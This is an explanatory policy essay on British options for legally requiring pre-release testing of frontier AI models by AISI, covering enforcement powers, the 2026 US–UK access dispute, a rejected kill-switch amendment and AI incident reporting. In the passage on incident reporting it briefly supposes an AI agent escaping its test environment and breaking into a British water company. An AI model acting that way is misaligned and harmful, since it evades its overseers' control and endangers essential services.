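Parliament had already passed a law that applied to foreign technology companies. The Online Safety Act 2023 became law on 26 October 2023, the day Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate" AI. It requires social media companies, search engines and other online services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful material. It covers services with links to the United Kingdom, such as a large number of British users, wherever the company is based.

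The regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from these companies and fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Failing to answer such a demand can be a criminal offence. In serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block it.

Compliance with the Act has been mixed so far. In July 2025 Reddit, a large American forum, introduced age checks for British users. Another American forum, 4chan, refused to answer Ofcom's requests for information and sued Ofcom in an American court. Ofcom fined it £20,000 that October, and 4chan refused to pay. Companies with a lot of business in Britain have reasons to comply, but one with no staff or assets there can ignore a fine, which leaves Ofcom with the option of blocking its site.

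OpenAI, Google and Anthropic resemble Reddit more than 4chan, since they sell to British businesses and employ people in London. A statute on frontier models could use much the same powers, so their being based in the United States was never a complete barrier to legislation.

The Online Safety Act applies to services that people in Britain already use, whereas AISI needs to see a model before anybody uses it. Parliament could deal with this by making testing a condition of sale, as it did with security standards for smart speakers and similar products. The condition would not affect a model that its developer did not want to sell in Britain.

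### The September 2026 episode under each design

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A few weeks earlier Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. These cases are a useful test of the three designs because the companies had a reason to refuse AISI access that was unrelated to their opinion of it.

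With only a duty on regulators, nothing would have changed, because the duty gave nobody a power to demand the models.

A legal right of access would have mattered most if the White House had asked Anthropic to withhold Claude Opus 5.5 rather than ordered it to. A company breaks no legal obligation by agreeing to such a request if British law doesn't require access. Had the law required it, Anthropic could have told American officials that withholding the model would be illegal in Britain and expose the company to a fine, which would have given it a reason to negotiate. Ministers would also have learned about the problem from a formal refusal rather than from journalists with anonymous sources.

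The White House could have responded by turning its request into an order, as the American government had done in June with export controls on two other Anthropic models. The company would then have had to choose which country's law to break. It would almost certainly have obeyed the United States, where it has its headquarters and could face much heavier consequences. An access right strengthens the position of a company that is willing to share its model, but does little once the company's own government has forbidden sharing.

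A regulator with the power to stop a release could have kept Opus 5.5 off the British market until AISI had tested it. If American agencies took three weeks and AISI then needed two, British customers would have received the model about five weeks after the companies were ready to release it. That delay might be reasonable for a model with dangerous capabilities but would be harder to defend for a modest upgrade.

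None of the designs would have given the government access to Mythos 5.1 if the law applied only to models on sale in Britain, because Anthropic did not offer it there. Parliament could write a wider law covering every model made by any company doing business in the country. Ministers would then have a claim against Anthropic's British operations, but its London staff might not have the model or any authority to share it.

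Once a company had refused, Britain would have had several options, most of them costly:

- **Publish the refusal.** This costs little, although it has less effect when the company can blame its own government.
- **Fine the company.** A fine works only if staying in Britain is worth more than paying it. If a developer earned 5% of its worldwide revenue in Britain, a fine of 10% would equal two years of its British sales, and leaving might be cheaper.
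- **Stop buying from it.** Ministers could exclude the company from government contracts, but departments that already depended on its models would have to replace them.
- **Refuse it access to the British market.** This is the strongest threat and the one that would most hurt British businesses, including those using the latest models to find and fix weaknesses in their software.

The last option would also protect the public less than it seems to, because criminals abroad could use the model to attack a British hospital whether or not the hospital could buy it. Britain would have to weigh this against the value of threatening to use the option, since a company that believes the threat may hand over the model.

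An access right would have been more useful in some earlier disputes. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before AISI had seen it, and there was no sign that Washington was involved. Google DeepMind is based in London and Google has a large British business, so the company would have found a legal demand very hard to ignore. If Parliament had passed such a law in 2024, AISI would probably have tested the model before its release.

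### The government's position in late 2026

In September 2026, ministers responded to one proposal for a power of this kind, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tabled by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones to create what he called "a necessary emergency kill switch". According to Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes legal briefings, the Lords amendments would have let a minister, as a last resort, order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems that threatened essential services.

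The government rejected the idea on 11 September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). Officials added that they were exploring whether further targeted measures were necessary. The spokesperson was right about models running abroad, but the proposal also covered systems in British data centres, which a minister could order shut down.

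On 12 October the minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said the government would look at how the same bill could bring serious AI incidents and near misses to its attention. A near miss might be an agent that escapes its test environment but is stopped before it does damage. Reports of such events would give officials warning signs that they would otherwise see only if a company chose to share them.

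The proposal was much weaker than the committee's. According to ITPro, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that ministers had only promised to consider it, and that the duty might fall on the "victims" who operate essential services rather than on AI companies. In that case, if an American developer's agent broke into a British water company, the water company would have to tell the authorities. The developer would have no duty to report it, even though it might know much more about what the agent had done and why.

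The bill had this structure before ministers considered adding AI incidents. It toughens rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and managed IT providers, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. It should make British organisations harder to attack regardless of which country an AI model comes from, but it gives AISI no right to test the model.

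By 30 November, Andy Burnham was acknowledging that the existing approach might not always be sufficient as AI improved, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. 10 Downing Street said the Budget had put another £500 million into cyber defences, testing frontier AI and protecting public services.

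AISI, the government's own testing body, had advised Burnham that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times. Ministers had said since 2023 that this kind of evidence would inform legislation. Burnham responded by seeking an international agreement before a domestic law. Less than two weeks earlier, Byrne's committee had argued that the search for an agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

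Backbenchers were proposing much stricter measures. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chaired the human rights committee, had introduced a private member's bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defined as AI capable of seriously damaging national security by overcoming human authorities. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted the bill, which lacked the government support that such bills usually need to become law. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government that wanted to be a global leader on regulation but was struggling to agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

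### The case against legislating

Some of the government's arguments for delay had weakened by late 2026. For example, ministers could no longer say they lacked testers after three years of AISI's work. Other objections remained, and some were stronger than in 2023.

One objection is that a British law might push people towards less controllable models. If the law delayed the best American models, some businesses might switch to Chinese open-weight models, which they could download without any company's permission. A regulator could ban British companies from using a particular open model, but the ban would be hard to enforce. This objection is strongest against long delays and much weaker against an access right that took a week or two and did not hold up the launch.

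Legislation could also protect the largest companies from competition, a risk the Lords committee raised in 2024. Very few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so Parliament could limit this risk by applying the law only to those models, as Sunak's ministers proposed in 2024. The risk will return if smaller companies learn to build powerful models cheaply.

The economic objection is harder to judge. A peer who favoured regulation told the Lords in June 2026 that Britain feared it would impede growth and pointed to Europe as a warning, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Byrne's committee replied that businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust, and cited estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Those estimates describe the possible gains from AI, so they do not show that regulating it would increase them. The committee may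 still be right that safeguards encourage adoption, especially among small firms that cannot check a model for themselves.

Ministers could also argue that existing law covers much of the harm. Narayan told an MP in January 2026 that data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules applied to AI, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. This is a fair answer about a biased recruitment tool but a poor one about a model that can help with a cyberattack, because the laws he listed do not give anyone the power to test the model before its release.

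Compulsion might also make companies less open with AISI, which is one reason to keep any regulator separate. But by 2026, voluntary cooperation had not guaranteed access either.

The most practical obstacle to a law was time. The parliamentary session had begun in May 2026, and a briefing on Mondaq expected the next King's Speech in late 2027 at the earliest. Byrne's committee had asked for its bill in the session that speech would open, so even if ministers accepted every recommendation, the new regulator might not have begun work until 2028 or later. Ministers could have acted sooner by introducing a short bill in the current session, or by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to give AISI a right of access and leaving the harder questions about a regulator until later.
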